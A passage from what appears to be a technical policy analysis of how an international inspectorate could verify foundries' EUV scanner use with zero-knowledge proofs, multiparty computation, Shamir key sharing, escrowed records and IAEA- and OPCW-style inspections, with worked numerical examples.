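Older proof systems have become faster too. Perry and Zhukov's warhead prototype used Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK. Kavousi and colleagues used Groth16 for a slightly larger circuit, with 25.7 million constraints, and generated a proof in 37 seconds on an Apple laptop, more than 50 times faster than the prototype. The comparison is loose because the software, hardware and circuits all differ, but such a large gap suggests that the prototype could be made much faster.

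They also tested folding, a form of batching in which the prover merges each new item into one running proof. Each addition took about 1.8 seconds. A foundry could fold in each lot as it finished and send the inspectorate only the final proof, which wouldn't reveal how many lots it covered.

| Method | What one run covers | Time per run | Computing for 200,000 lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16, Perry and Zhukov | One warhead event | 37 minutes | 170 servers all month |
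| Groth16, Kavousi and colleagues | Up to eight transactions | 37 seconds | Three laptops all month |
| Folding, Kavousi and colleagues | One more transaction | 1.8 seconds | One laptop for about four days |
| Flock, Rothblum | Hashing for one lot | Under a millisecond | One processor core for two minutes |

Graphics processors (GPUs) might help further. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPUs can generate Groth16 proofs up to about 200 times faster than ordinary processors. But the gain depends on memory. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested another proof system on GPUs with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory. The proving time rose steeply once the data filled the memory, and a good conventional computer could be faster. The largest circuits tested had about 34 million constraints, not many more than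 the warhead rules.

A foundry could also avoid custom circuits by using a system that proves an ordinary program ran correctly. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security foundations* (2025) reports that the time such systems need to prove a block of Ethereum transactions fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in nine months, while costs fell 45-fold. Experts from both sides would find an ordinary program easier to review than millions of equations. But the foundation warns that many of these proof systems depend on unproven mathematical conjectures.

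### Trusting the setup and the checker

Groth16 needs a trusted setup, in which participants generate public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who kept all of them could forge a proof of a false statement, and the proof would pass verification.

The participants can generate the parameters jointly, so that a forger would need every participant's secret. This works unusually well between rivals because only one participant has to be honest. If the United States and China each contribute a secret and then destroy it, neither has to trust the other. However, Groth16 needs a new setup whenever the circuit changes, for example when the parties revise a rule for a new scanner model. Carolino and colleagues point out that PlonK, another common system, needs only one setup for all circuits, and that systems called STARKs need none.

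| System | Setup | Checking a proof | What the inspectorate has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One per circuit | Milliseconds, whatever the circuit's size | One honest participant in every setup, and elliptic curves |
| PlonK | One for all circuits | Constant, whatever the circuit's size | One honest participant in a single setup, and elliptic curves |
| Bulletproofs | None | A few milliseconds for one range | Elliptic curves |
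| STARKs | None | Slower for larger circuits | A hash function and, in some versions, unproven conjectures |

The security of elliptic curves has been in doubt since the announcement by OpenAI and Anthropic in December, which is a reason to prefer proofs that need only a hash function.

Mistakes in the software have done more damage than broken mathematics. In March 2026 the cryptocurrency service FoomCash lost $2.26 million because two of its Groth16 parameters were identical when they should have been different. Its checker therefore accepted any proof, according to Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026), and a second service, Veil Cash, had made the same error. Both services used tools that zkSecurity, a research group, describes as probably the most popular for such proofs. The next month OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) described a flaw in software that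 protected a cryptocurrency worth about $60 million. The checker used four values from the prover without confirming that they were right, so a dishonest prover could have proved anything.

Thieves found the FoomCash error because there was money to steal, and the missing money revealed the theft. A foundry that exploited a similar flaw would leave no such trace. Each state should therefore write its own checker from the published specification and test it with proofs known to be false. An error would then go unnoticed only if both states' teams had made it.

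### A total across rival foundries

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret, so a worldwide total can be published without any foundry disclosing its own figure.

Employers in Boston have used this method for about a decade to measure pay gaps. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes how each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, sends the disguised totals to the university's server, and sends the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers from all the employers and gives the server only the sum. The server subtracts that sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined payroll.

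With three foundries, the calculation could look like this.

| Foundry | True passes (millions) | Random number | Disguised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 41 | 46 |
| B | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Sum | 10 | 146 | 156 |

The server receives only the last column and the sum of 146, and subtracts to get 10. In practice the random numbers would be far larger, so that a disguised figure would reveal nothing about the true one.

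The Boston project shows that ordinary companies will use such a system. Its first report covered payroll data for 112,600 employees (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*), and a later one covered 156,000, or 14 percent of the area's workforce (Boston University, *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*). The 2023 results showed that the gap between men's and women's pay had narrowed from 30 to 21 cents on the dollar (Wojtanik 2023, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*). Massachusetts has since chosen Boston University to build a platform for statewide wage reports, using data from employers of 100 or more people. But case studies of the technology are still fairly scarce, according to the Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice*, and the Boston project did not test the system with participants trying to evade an arms control treaty.

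If the university and the third party combined their data, they could uncover every employer's figures. A scanner treaty could give the two roles to the United States and China, which are unlikely to cooperate against the foundries. This arrangement would be vulnerable to espionage, since a state that broke into the other's server would have both halves of each figure. Splitting each figure among more parties would make theft harder.

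The Boston method also has no way to check the figure each employer enters. Pedersen commitments can partly fix this. If every foundry has already given the inspectorate a commitment to its monthly total, inspectors can multiply those commitments to get a commitment to the worldwide total. The foundries then run the disguised addition twice, once for their totals and once for their random values $r$, and the two sums should open the product. If a foundry entered a different figure from the one it had committed to, the sums would not open the product.

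But a total that is unsafe to publish remains unsafe however it is calculated, because a foundry can still subtract its own figure from the published result. The parties would have to apply the p-percent rule before they agreed to publish, and they would need another secret calculation to apply it without seeing the figures.

### Matching the factory's count with the scanner maker's

Multiparty computation could also compare the foundry's pass count with ASML's service records. The inspectorate would learn only whether the two counts agreed within, say, 500 passes. If the foundry declared 100,000 passes and ASML's records showed 100,040, the answer would be yes, but if the foundry had left out 10,000 passes, the answer would be no.

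One way to do this is a garbled circuit. ASML's computer would build a logic circuit for the comparison and encrypt every possible result of each gate. The foundry's computer would receive keys that unlock only one result per gate, which would let it reach the final answer without learning ASML's number. Comparing two numbers of this size takes a few hundred gates at most, which is trivial for a modern computer.

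Both companies would have to commit to their counts beforehand and run the comparison only once a month. Otherwise the foundry could try one figure after another until it got a yes, and then declare that figure. A basic garbled circuit also assumes that both sides follow the instructions, so a treaty would need a stronger version that catches a party who builds the circuit wrongly.

If the inspectorate already receives exact totals from the foundry, ASML and the foundry can skip the private comparison. Each can send its figure in a sealed commitment, and both can open them at the same time. The private comparison is more useful when the foundry proves only that its total stayed below a cap, or when ASML doesn't want to give a customer's figures to an international body. With either method, the two counts may come from the same counter inside the scanner. A match would then show that the foundry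 had copied the number honestly, but not that ASML's software had counted correctly.

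## Holding the detailed records in joint custody

These proofs and commitments are useful only while the full records exist. Treating every failure to open a record as a failed inspection would punish an honest foundry that lost its records in a fire. A foundry that had hidden 10,000 passes might also lose its log on purpose, preferring the penalty for a lost log to the penalty for a false one. The parties therefore need a second copy that the foundry can't lose or withhold, held in joint escrow so that no party can read it alone.

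### Where the records could sit

| Place | Who could read them | Who could destroy them | Who could seize or subpoena them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own servers | The foundry | The foundry | The host state's police and courts |
| A sealed store at the plant, encrypted | Key holders who can get into the room | The foundry or host state, by breaking a seal | The host state or an invading army, but only in encrypted form |
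| A neutral body, unencrypted | Its staff, and anyone who hacks or bribes them | Its staff | Local courts, unless the body has legal immunity |
| Servers abroad, encrypted | Key holders, and anyone who later breaks the encryption | The storage company or its government | Courts and spies there, but only in encrypted form |

Leaving all the detailed records with the foundry exposes nothing new but doesn't solve the problem. A neutral body that held readable records would be an obvious target for spies. It might also struggle to stay neutral, since an American court, for example, can order an American cloud company to hand over data it stores in another country.

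The remaining choice is whether to keep the records in a sealed store at the plant or on encrypted servers abroad. The host state can always keep inspectors out of a room on its own territory, although everyone would know it had. It can't block access to a copy abroad, but it also can't get that copy back if the treaty collapses.

Chemical weapons inspectors keep their most sensitive papers at the plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one plant to stay there "under lock and key". The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) applies the same option to process parameters and to lists of customers and the quantities each bought. These closely correspond to a foundry's dose settings and order book.

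A scanner treaty could divide the records in the same way. The four fields that inspectors may open (time slot, wafer passes, pass counter and purpose) would go to an encrypted store abroad, where the host state couldn't withhold them. Exact times, dose, overlay and customer names would stay in a sealed store at the plant. The copy abroad would still need strong encryption, because a long series of entries can reveal the dose. Taiwan would also need to exempt encrypted copies from its ban on disclosing process technology.

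### Splitting a key into shares

Once the records are encrypted, the parties mainly have to guard a short key. Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method, splits a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it while any smaller group learns nothing about it. With a threshold of three, the method works because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The foundry picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and forms

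$$f(x) = 42 + 5x + 7x^2 \pmod{97}$$

The first holder receives $f(1) = 54$ and the second $f(2) = 80$. For the third, the sum is 120, which leaves a remainder of 23. A fourth holder would receive 77, and the foundry could create more shares in the same way. Any three of them recover the key. For the first three, the calculation is

$$3 \times 54 - 3 \times 80 + 23 = -55 \equiv 42 \pmod{97}$$

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 don't depend on the secret. They come from drawing the parabola through the points at 1, 2 and 3 and reading its value at zero.

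The first two holders can work out only that the key equals the third share minus 78, modulo 97. If the third share is 23, the key is 42, but if it is 88, the key is 10. The third share could be any number from 0 to 96, so the key could be too. No amount of computing power would narrow it down. A real key would have 256 bits and need a much larger modulus.

### Seven holders for one plant

Requiring every holder to take part is risky. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees. The association required all three parts to count the votes so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election. NDTV reported that it would require only two of the three parts in future.

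A foundry's records need more holders because some holders will be allies. With five holders and a threshold of three, the foundry, the host state and one friendly government could block any opening. A better split has seven shares and a threshold of four. For a plant in Taiwan, the holders could be the foundry, the host government, the inspectorate, the United States, China and two countries that neither power controls. For a plant in China, the Chinese government would already hold a share as host, so a state friendly to it could take the remaining share.

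The table tests this split, assuming that each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of having lost its share when someone needs it.

| Situation | Shares potentially available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 7 | Lost shares prevent an opening about once in 5,000 attempts |
| Foundry and host state refuse | 5 | Lost shares prevent an opening 2 percent of the time |
| Foundry, host state and a friendly state refuse | 4 | Lost shares prevent an opening 19 percent of the time |
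| A rival state steals the inspectorate's share | 2 | The rival can read nothing |
| A rival state, the inspectorate and both neutral states collude | 4 | They can read any record they can copy |

Changing the threshold can't fix the problem in the last row, because any group that can open records over the foundry's objection can also open them without its knowledge. The sealed store limits the damage, since such a group would have to enter the plant to reach the dose settings.

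A patient thief might also steal one share a year. The holders can guard against this by refreshing their shares, which means adding points from a new random parabola that equals zero at $x = 0$. In the small example, adding $11x + 3x^2$ changes the shares from 54, 80 and 23 to 68, 17 and 83. The key is still 42, but a thief who combined the old 54 and 80 with the new 83 would get 5. The holders have to delete their old shares for this to work.

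Opening one record must not unlock the rest, so the foundry should encrypt each field of each lot with its own key and split each key into seven shares, one per holder. At 32 bytes a share and 32,000 fields a month, each holder would receive about one megabyte a month for each scanner, or 51 megabytes for a plant with 50 scanners.

The foundry could still sabotage the escrow by storing random data or handing out shares that don't fit together. Regular drills would expose this. If the holders opened the pass counts of 30 randomly chosen lots and compared them with the daily roots, they would have a 96 percent chance of catching a foundry that had spoiled a tenth of its records. For the fields in the sealed store, a computer in the room could do the comparison and display only whether they matched.

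### How existing inspectorates protect secrets

The rights and obligations of the IAEA and of states come from two standard texts, according to IAEA (2016), a guide for states on reporting. The standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may share specific information only with its governing board and with staff who need it. A state can also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking a copy. The Additional Protocol, a later text that gives inspectors wider access, requires a strict confidentiality regime that the board approves and periodically reviews.

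The OPCW's public rules are more specific about daily practice. The 2017 policy has three levels of classification, and the state that supplies information chooses its level. Process parameters and customer lists usually belong in the highest, "Highly Protected". The secretariat has to record who looked at each confidential item and when. One internal office runs the system, and a separate one audits it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to information about it. Inspectors may not record sensitive facts that they come across by accident and that are unrelated to the treaty.

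Two of the OPCW's rules would worry a foundry. Under the annex, staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A dose setting can stay useful for longer than that, although the staff's general duty of silence has no end date. The annex also says the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. It does provide for a commission to settle confidentiality disputes that involve both a state and the organisation, and the commission met in May 2024 (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). But a foundry that lost a process secret would probably want a compensation fund as well.

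The OPCW has had at least one serious breach of confidentiality. In May 2019 an unauthorised engineering assessment related to its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on a website. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that a former inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. He had exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account and shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second former inspector had kept discussing confidential material with staff after leaving.

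External investigators interviewed 29 people but couldn't establish who had sent the document to the website. Both men, who were also challenging the OPCW's work on Douma, refused to cooperate. The report is the OPCW's own account of that dispute. The OPCW responded with compulsory training, annual declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

Splitting a key would not have prevented this breach, because the first inspector had worked with the material legitimately. A computer that couldn't copy files to a USB drive would have made it harder. The motive is also relevant, because scanner inspectors would sometimes disagree about whether a foundry had cheated. An inspector who could officially record a dissent would have less reason to take the evidence outside the inspectorate.

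### Draft rules for an opening

The following rules adapt the OPCW's practice to scanner records.

1. The inspectorate may request an opening only if a mismatch remains after the foundry has had a chance to explain it. The request names the scanner, the dates and the question, and at least four holders have to release their shares.
2. Inspectors first open the pass counts, counter readings and purposes for those dates. They may then open up to six neighbouring time slots. They may see exact times only if the other fields leave the question unanswered.
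3. Inspectors never see dose, overlay or customer names. If a dispute depends on them, an expert acceptable to both the foundry and the inspectorate examines them in the sealed store and answers one agreed question, such as whether the doses, times and counts fit together.
4. Two inspectors, a foundry engineer and an official of the host state attend. They leave phones outside and use a computer with no network connection.
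5. Inspectors write only on numbered sheets, and the foundry gets a copy of each. No sheet leaves the room without one.
6. Everyone present watches a technician wipe the computer before they leave. After three years the holders destroy their key shares, unless a dispute about those records is still open.

The foundry could abuse the fifth rule by claiming that an inconvenient fact was irrelevant. Under the OPCW's policy, a state can't keep information out of the preliminary findings if the inspection team still considers it relevant after full consultation. A scanner treaty should give its inspectors the same final say over the four openable fields.

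The sixth rule works even if three of the seven holders secretly keep their shares, because three shares aren't enough to rebuild the key. The time limit differs from the OPCW's practice, where secrecy lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a term. Three years should be long enough to settle most disputes, and after that a spy would gain little from records that nobody can open.

### How long the protection must last

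Binding has to last only as long as a dispute is possible. If a foundry learned in 2040 how to open an old commitment to a false number, it would gain nothing, because the parties would have closed the accounts it covered years before. Secrecy may have to last longer, because someone who copied an encrypted dose setting in 2027 could wait ten years for a way to read it, and the setting might still be useful.

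Governments already worry about such stored copies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. It also reports that a presidential order in June gave American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. An escrow that waited until 2035 to switch could leave some process settings exposed into the 2040s.

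A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms and factor large numbers, which would break elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, an older encryption method. It would help much less against hash functions and AES, the standard cipher for stored data. Finding a 256-bit AES key would still take about $2^{128}$ steps.

| Part of the scheme | Would the data stay secret? | Could someone cheat? |
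|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments and daily roots | Yes | No |
| Pedersen commitments | Yes, against any computer | Yes, by opening them to a false number |
| Groth16, PlonK and Bulletproofs | Yes, old proofs would still reveal nothing | Yes, by proving false statements |
| STARKs | Yes, if the version hides its data | No, if the hash function is sound |
| Records encrypted with AES and a 256-bit key | Yes | Not applicable |
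| Key shares sent using elliptic curves or RSA | No, including shares intercepted years earlier | Not applicable |

Secrecy is therefore most vulnerable when the shares are delivered. A spy who recorded the deliveries to four holders could later rebuild the keys and read any stolen copy of the records. The usual replacement for elliptic curves is ML-KEM, a NIST standard for exchanging keys. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices it uses have extra algebraic structure that makes it faster.

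In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ for a fixed number of structured components, each of size $n$. For very large $n$, that is much faster than earlier attacks. But ML-KEM keeps $n$ at 256 and adds components to increase security. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few for the new algorithm to break ML-KEM's smallest version. The older attacks need fewer operations, but they are also impractical.

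The panel also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and that other results in the same work strengthened the case for these lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises current users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to move to those standards faster.

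That is reassuring for now, but a foundry's secrets must stay safe for at least a decade, and the panel expects the attack to improve soon. The panel recommends using the highest security level available, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a weak scheme is easy to replace. For the escrow, the foundry could combine a key from ML-KEM with one from an unrelated method, so that a spy would have to break both.

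The foundry could also avoid the problem by not sending the shares over a network. A month's shares for a 50-scanner plant fit easily on a memory stick, and a courier could take one to each holder. The foundry would encrypt each stick with AES, using a key that the two sides had exchanged in person. This would be slow, but nobody needs the shares urgently.

Replacing a weak scheme protects only the records that the foundry encrypts afterwards. If a spy has already copied older records, neither new encryption nor destroying the key shares can protect that copy. This is a strong reason to keep the dose settings in the sealed store at the plant or leave them out of the escrow.

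## Checking declarations on site and settling mismatches

Even with every record in escrow, the log could be false, so inspectors have to compare it with the plant. Nuclear inspectors do this with a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator of a nuclear fuel plant enters its receipts, production and shipments each day. Inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice and check whether the entries match what they find. The operator doesn't know which dates they will pick, so it has to declare every day as if they were coming. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes such visits as part of the agency's approach to fuel fabrication plants and as an option at other kinds of plant. A scanner's daily root would work like a mailbox entry that stays sealed until the foundry opens it.

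### The Brookhaven study

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated how the method might work at a hypothetical uranium enrichment plant. The aim was a 50 percent chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator would keep each cylinder on site for an agreed holding time so that inspectors had a chance to weigh and sample it. Fewer visits required a longer holding time.

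| Random inspections a year | Holding time (days) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

The existing system had 12 scheduled inspections a year and a holding time of about 30 days. Boyer, Gordon and Jo thought 10 to 14 random visits would suit both sides.

They also considered an operator who secretly enriches undeclared uranium. In their example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 percent and needs 19 days to produce the 75 kilograms. During those days, undeclared cylinders are connected to the plant. The operator stops cheating for the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days in which it might cheat. The chance that at least one of $r$ random visits falls in the 19 days is

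$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{19}{351}\right)^r$$

Thirteen visits give a 51 percent chance of finding the cylinders. The formula assumes that inspectors who arrive during the 19 days always find them, but the operator might disconnect them after the inspectorate announces a visit and before inspectors reach the stations. The study therefore adds cameras, which could start recording at the announcement or run all the time, so that inspectors could check every day's declaration against the video.

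Random visits are less effective against an operator who cheats quickly. In a later paper, Boyer and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits could catch the production of highly enriched uranium only if making a significant quantity took 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants. Large plants would need permanently installed instruments, and inspectors would visit four to seven times a year, partly to check those instruments for tampering.

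At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner could carry out 10,000 undeclared passes in about 45 hours. An inspector who arrived at a random moment that month would have a 6 percent chance of being there during one of them. Inspectors should therefore look for the wafers, which stay in the plant for weeks while other machines work on them. If each wafer needs 20 passes on this scanner, the 10,000 passes belong to 500 wafers.

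Suppose the foundry has 40,000 unfinished wafers in 1,600 carriers, and the 500 undeclared wafers fill 20 of those carriers for two months. Inspectors who pick 50 carriers at random and ask for their records have a 47 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. A second visit in the same two months raises that to 72 percent. Unlike the enrichment plant, the foundry wouldn't have to delay its shipments, because wafers stay in the factory for a long time anyway. The calculation assumes that the foundry can't keep the 20 carriers in a room the inspectors never see.

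### How many records to open

Inspectors can also ask the foundry to open a random sample of its committed records. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the size of such a sample:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of lots, $D$ is the number with false records, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 1 percent of a scanner's 4,000 lots are misdeclared, opening 300 lots gives a chance of just over 95 percent of finding at least one of the 40 false records. The table shows the sample size needed for the three detection levels that the IAEA commonly uses, and for a 95 percent level.

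| False lots among 4,000 | 20 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 218 | 637 | 1,751 | 2,109 |
| 40 | 23 | 69 | 224 | 289 |
| 400 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

The parties should choose the row based on how much hidden production would matter to them. Understating a lot of 25 wafers can hide at most 25 passes, so a foundry would need at least 400 false lots to hide 10,000 passes this way. Opening the records of 30 lots would then be enough. Forty false lots could hide at most 1,000 passes, or 50 finished wafers, which may be too few to justify opening ten times as many records.

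These figures apply only if inspectors recognise a false record when they see one, which requires them to count the wafers in the lot's carrier or compare the record with ASML's data.

Opening 300 lots exposes 7.5 percent of the month's records. If the scanner prints 20 layers equally often, the sample will contain about 15 lots of each, so full records would reveal the dose and overlay for every layer. If the foundry opens only the pass count and the five-minute time slot, inspectors see repeated pass counts of 25 and about ten scattered times a day. Counter readings reveal more, because two readings a few hours apart show how busy the scanner was in between. The foundry could open those for a smaller sample, perhaps 30 lots.

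No sample of recorded lots, however large, can reveal a lot that the foundry never recorded.

### From the floor to the record

Inspectors have to start on the factory floor to find missing records. For example, an inspector standing by a scanner at 10:42 on 9 June notes the label on a wafer carrier and the reading on the machine's pass counter, 5,228,417. The inspector keeps the note private until the foundry has handed over that evening's root, then asks the foundry to open the matching entry. If the entry doesn't exist, or its counter reading isn't consistent with the note, the foundry has to explain why.

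If the foundry leaves a tenth of its lots out of the log, 30 such observations have a 96 percent chance of including at least one omitted lot. Making them would take perhaps an afternoon in a plant with 50 scanners. However, the foundry could log every lot while inspectors are in the building and omit some at other times. The counter makes this harder to hide because it includes every pass since the last visit. Inspectors also need time to put on cleanroom suits and reach the scanners, so each scanner could send a commitment to its counter reading as soon as the inspectorate announces a visit. Cameras could watch the carriers until the inspectors arrive.

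*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar check for data centres. Auditors would read the chips' serial numbers by eye, compare them with inventory records and the numbers reported to the US government, and take photographs marked with the time and place. A foundry would probably object to photographs near its scanners, but handwritten notes of the labels and counter readings would usually be enough.

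Inspectors should also walk through the plant with a floor plan and look for scanners missing from the declared list. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* describes a more thorough version that begins before construction starts. Inspectors compare the drawings with the finished building, list the essential equipment and look for spare capacity. With either method, inspectors would still miss a scanner in an undeclared building.

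### Totals from outside the log

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) argues that the IAEA's system works because it compares information from states, its own inspections and other sources. A chip factory also produces several totals that inspectors can compare without seeing any process settings.

| Total | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
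| Blank wafers bought | Production on wafers that never entered the log | Wafers from a secret supplier, or test wafers that the foundry has cleaned and reused |
| Masks received | A product or layer missing from the records | Extra wafers printed with a declared mask |
| Electricity used | A plant running during a declared shutdown | A change of a few percent in output |
| Finished wafers shipped | Output above the declared number | Wafers that leave half-finished |

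The figures for blank wafers and masks should come from the suppliers, because a foundry that falsified its log could falsify its purchase records too. Electricity is the weakest check on volume, because idle machines use power too.

Although wafer passes obey no conservation law, wafers do. Inspectors can therefore draw up a balance much like the one for uranium:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{bought} - \text{shipped} - \text{scrapped} - \text{closing stock}$$

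If a plant starts the month with 60,000 wafers of all kinds, buys 21,000, ships 20,000, scraps 700 and ends with 60,200, 100 wafers are missing. The scrap figure is the easiest to falsify, because a foundry could report good wafers as broken and finish them elsewhere. The IAEA's guide recommends estimating normal process losses to expose false claims of loss.

A scanner treaty could also require the foundry to keep scrapped wafers for two weeks in case inspectors come. Staff could leave the wafers in closed boxes to hide the patterns, and inspectors could weigh the boxes to estimate how many wafers are inside. A standard 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 25 of them add 3.2 kilograms to the weight of a box.

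A foundry with two plants might move wafers between them to cover a shortage at one before an inspection. The IAEA guards against this kind of borrowing between nuclear facilities with random visits, or by inspecting the facilities at about the same time.

Cold War missile inspections offer a precedent for checking shipments. Scher and colleagues note that monitors under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories, but could not enter the vehicles or the factories. Inspectors at a foundry's gate could similarly count boxes of finished wafers. The number of wafers scrapped would interest competitors, so only the inspectorate should receive the full wafer balance.

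### When two figures disagree

Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, such as a crash, a new counter or a wafer lot that runs past midnight at the end of the month. The foundry should report such events as exceptions, as in the warhead scheme, but it will sometimes forget.

The IAEA calls an inconsistency between records, or between records and what inspectors see, a "discrepancy". It reserves "anomaly" for an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents it from reaching a conclusion. Its examples include refused access and signs of tampering. A scanner treaty should keep this distinction, so that inspectors respond to a missing lot with a letter but to a broken seal on the pass counter with an immediate visit.

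The parties also need to agree on a tolerance in advance. Suppose that honest differences between a scanner's counter and its declaration average zero and have a standard deviation of 200 passes a month. At the IAEA's usual false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, the tolerance would be about 465 passes, and a plant with 50 scanners checked monthly would still produce about six false alarms a year. Each investigation should therefore start confidentially, since news of one could hurt an innocent foundry.

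A foundry that knew the tolerance could understate every scanner's passes by 400 a month. With 50 scanners, that would hide 240,000 passes a year, or nearly 2,900 finished wafers at 84 passes each. A second tolerance for the running total would expose this, because honest errors mostly cancel out over time. After a year, they should rarely add up to more than about 1,600 passes for one scanner, while deliberate understatement would add up to 4,800.

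If a mismatch exceeds the tolerance, the inspectorate can work through four steps.

| Step | Suggested time limit | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 10 days | What the foundry offers as evidence |
| Limited opening of records | 10 more days | Pass counts, counter readings and purposes for the dates in question |
| Visit under managed access | Two more weeks | Scanners and wafer carriers, with unrelated equipment covered |
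| Challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice | Any site relevant to the suspicion, declared or not |

The ten-day limit comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. If a state's written answer is unsatisfactory, the convention's executive council can ask experts to examine the evidence. A concern still unresolved after 60 days can go to a special session of all members. Any member can request a challenge inspection without waiting for these steps.

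Managed access means that the host limits what inspectors see, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists methods such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, or letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered does not violate the treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests random selection for data centres too, with inspectors examining only a few chips or racks.

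In a chip factory, staff could cover the labels on the masks and switch off the screens that show dose and overlay, but leave the counters and carriers visible. If the foundry wanted to keep inspectors out of a room, it could let one look in from the doorway.

A challenge inspection under the convention can begin 12 hours after the host learns which site the inspectors want to see. At a declared plant, the inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of entering the country, and the briefing there may last no more than three hours. At other sites, the host can delay access for up to 108 hours. Nobody could dismantle and remove an EUV scanner that quickly, but someone could carry out a box of wafers in minutes. The host doesn't have to start recording vehicles that leave the site until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. A scanner treaty should require the host to start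 recording as soon as it receives notice.

### A gap of 3 percent

Suppose a foundry declares 100,000 passes for one scanner in June, but the scanner's counter has advanced by 103,000. The 3,000 undeclared passes exceed the parties' agreed tolerance of 500 and would be enough for 150 finished wafers, at 20 passes each.

The inspectorate asks for an explanation. Eight days later, the foundry replies that ASML's engineers replaced a part on 12 June and ran test wafers that never entered the production log. ASML's service record confirms 1,900 test passes. Maintenance passes count toward the declared total, so the foundry raises its declaration to 101,900, which leaves a gap of 1,100 passes.

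The inspectorate then requests a limited opening. Its computer at the plant holds daily counts, which show that the rest of the gap arose on 21 June. Inspectors open a counter reading from the middle of that day and compare it with the total recorded passes up to that point, which the foundry can prove without opening the other lots. The comparison shows which half of the day contains the jump. They keep halving the remaining period and find the jump after about seven openings. The counter advanced by 1,100 between 1:00 and 6:30 in the morning, although the log shows no lots for that period. They open six of the time slots in that period, and all are empty.

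The foundry now says that its logging server failed that night and produces a list of 44 lots from another system. Inspectors visit under managed access and find 41 of the 44 carriers still in the plant, with 25 wafers in each. The other three lots have shipped, and the weights recorded at the gate match. To check that the foundry hasn't just picked 44 convenient lots, inspectors choose five of them and ask it to open the links between their records. Each lot has one fewer recorded scanner visit than other lots of the same product at the same stage, which is what a night of missing logs would cause.

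The foundry corrects its declaration to 103,000, and the inspectorate closes the case. If the scanner's limit had been 102,000, the foundry would have exceeded it, even though it had an honest explanation for every pass.

If the foundry had been unable to show inspectors the carriers, they would have checked the wafer balance and the company's other plants, and another state could reasonably have requested a challenge inspection. The remaining 1,100 passes amount to only 55 finished wafers, and few governments would start a crisis over that number. But a scanner that ran for more than five hours without leaving a record suggests that the foundry can hide production whenever it likes.

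### Inspections as a cover for spying

A state might also request a challenge inspection mainly to see inside a rival's best factory. Even with covers and blank screens, an experienced engineer could learn a good deal from the layout and the choice of machines.

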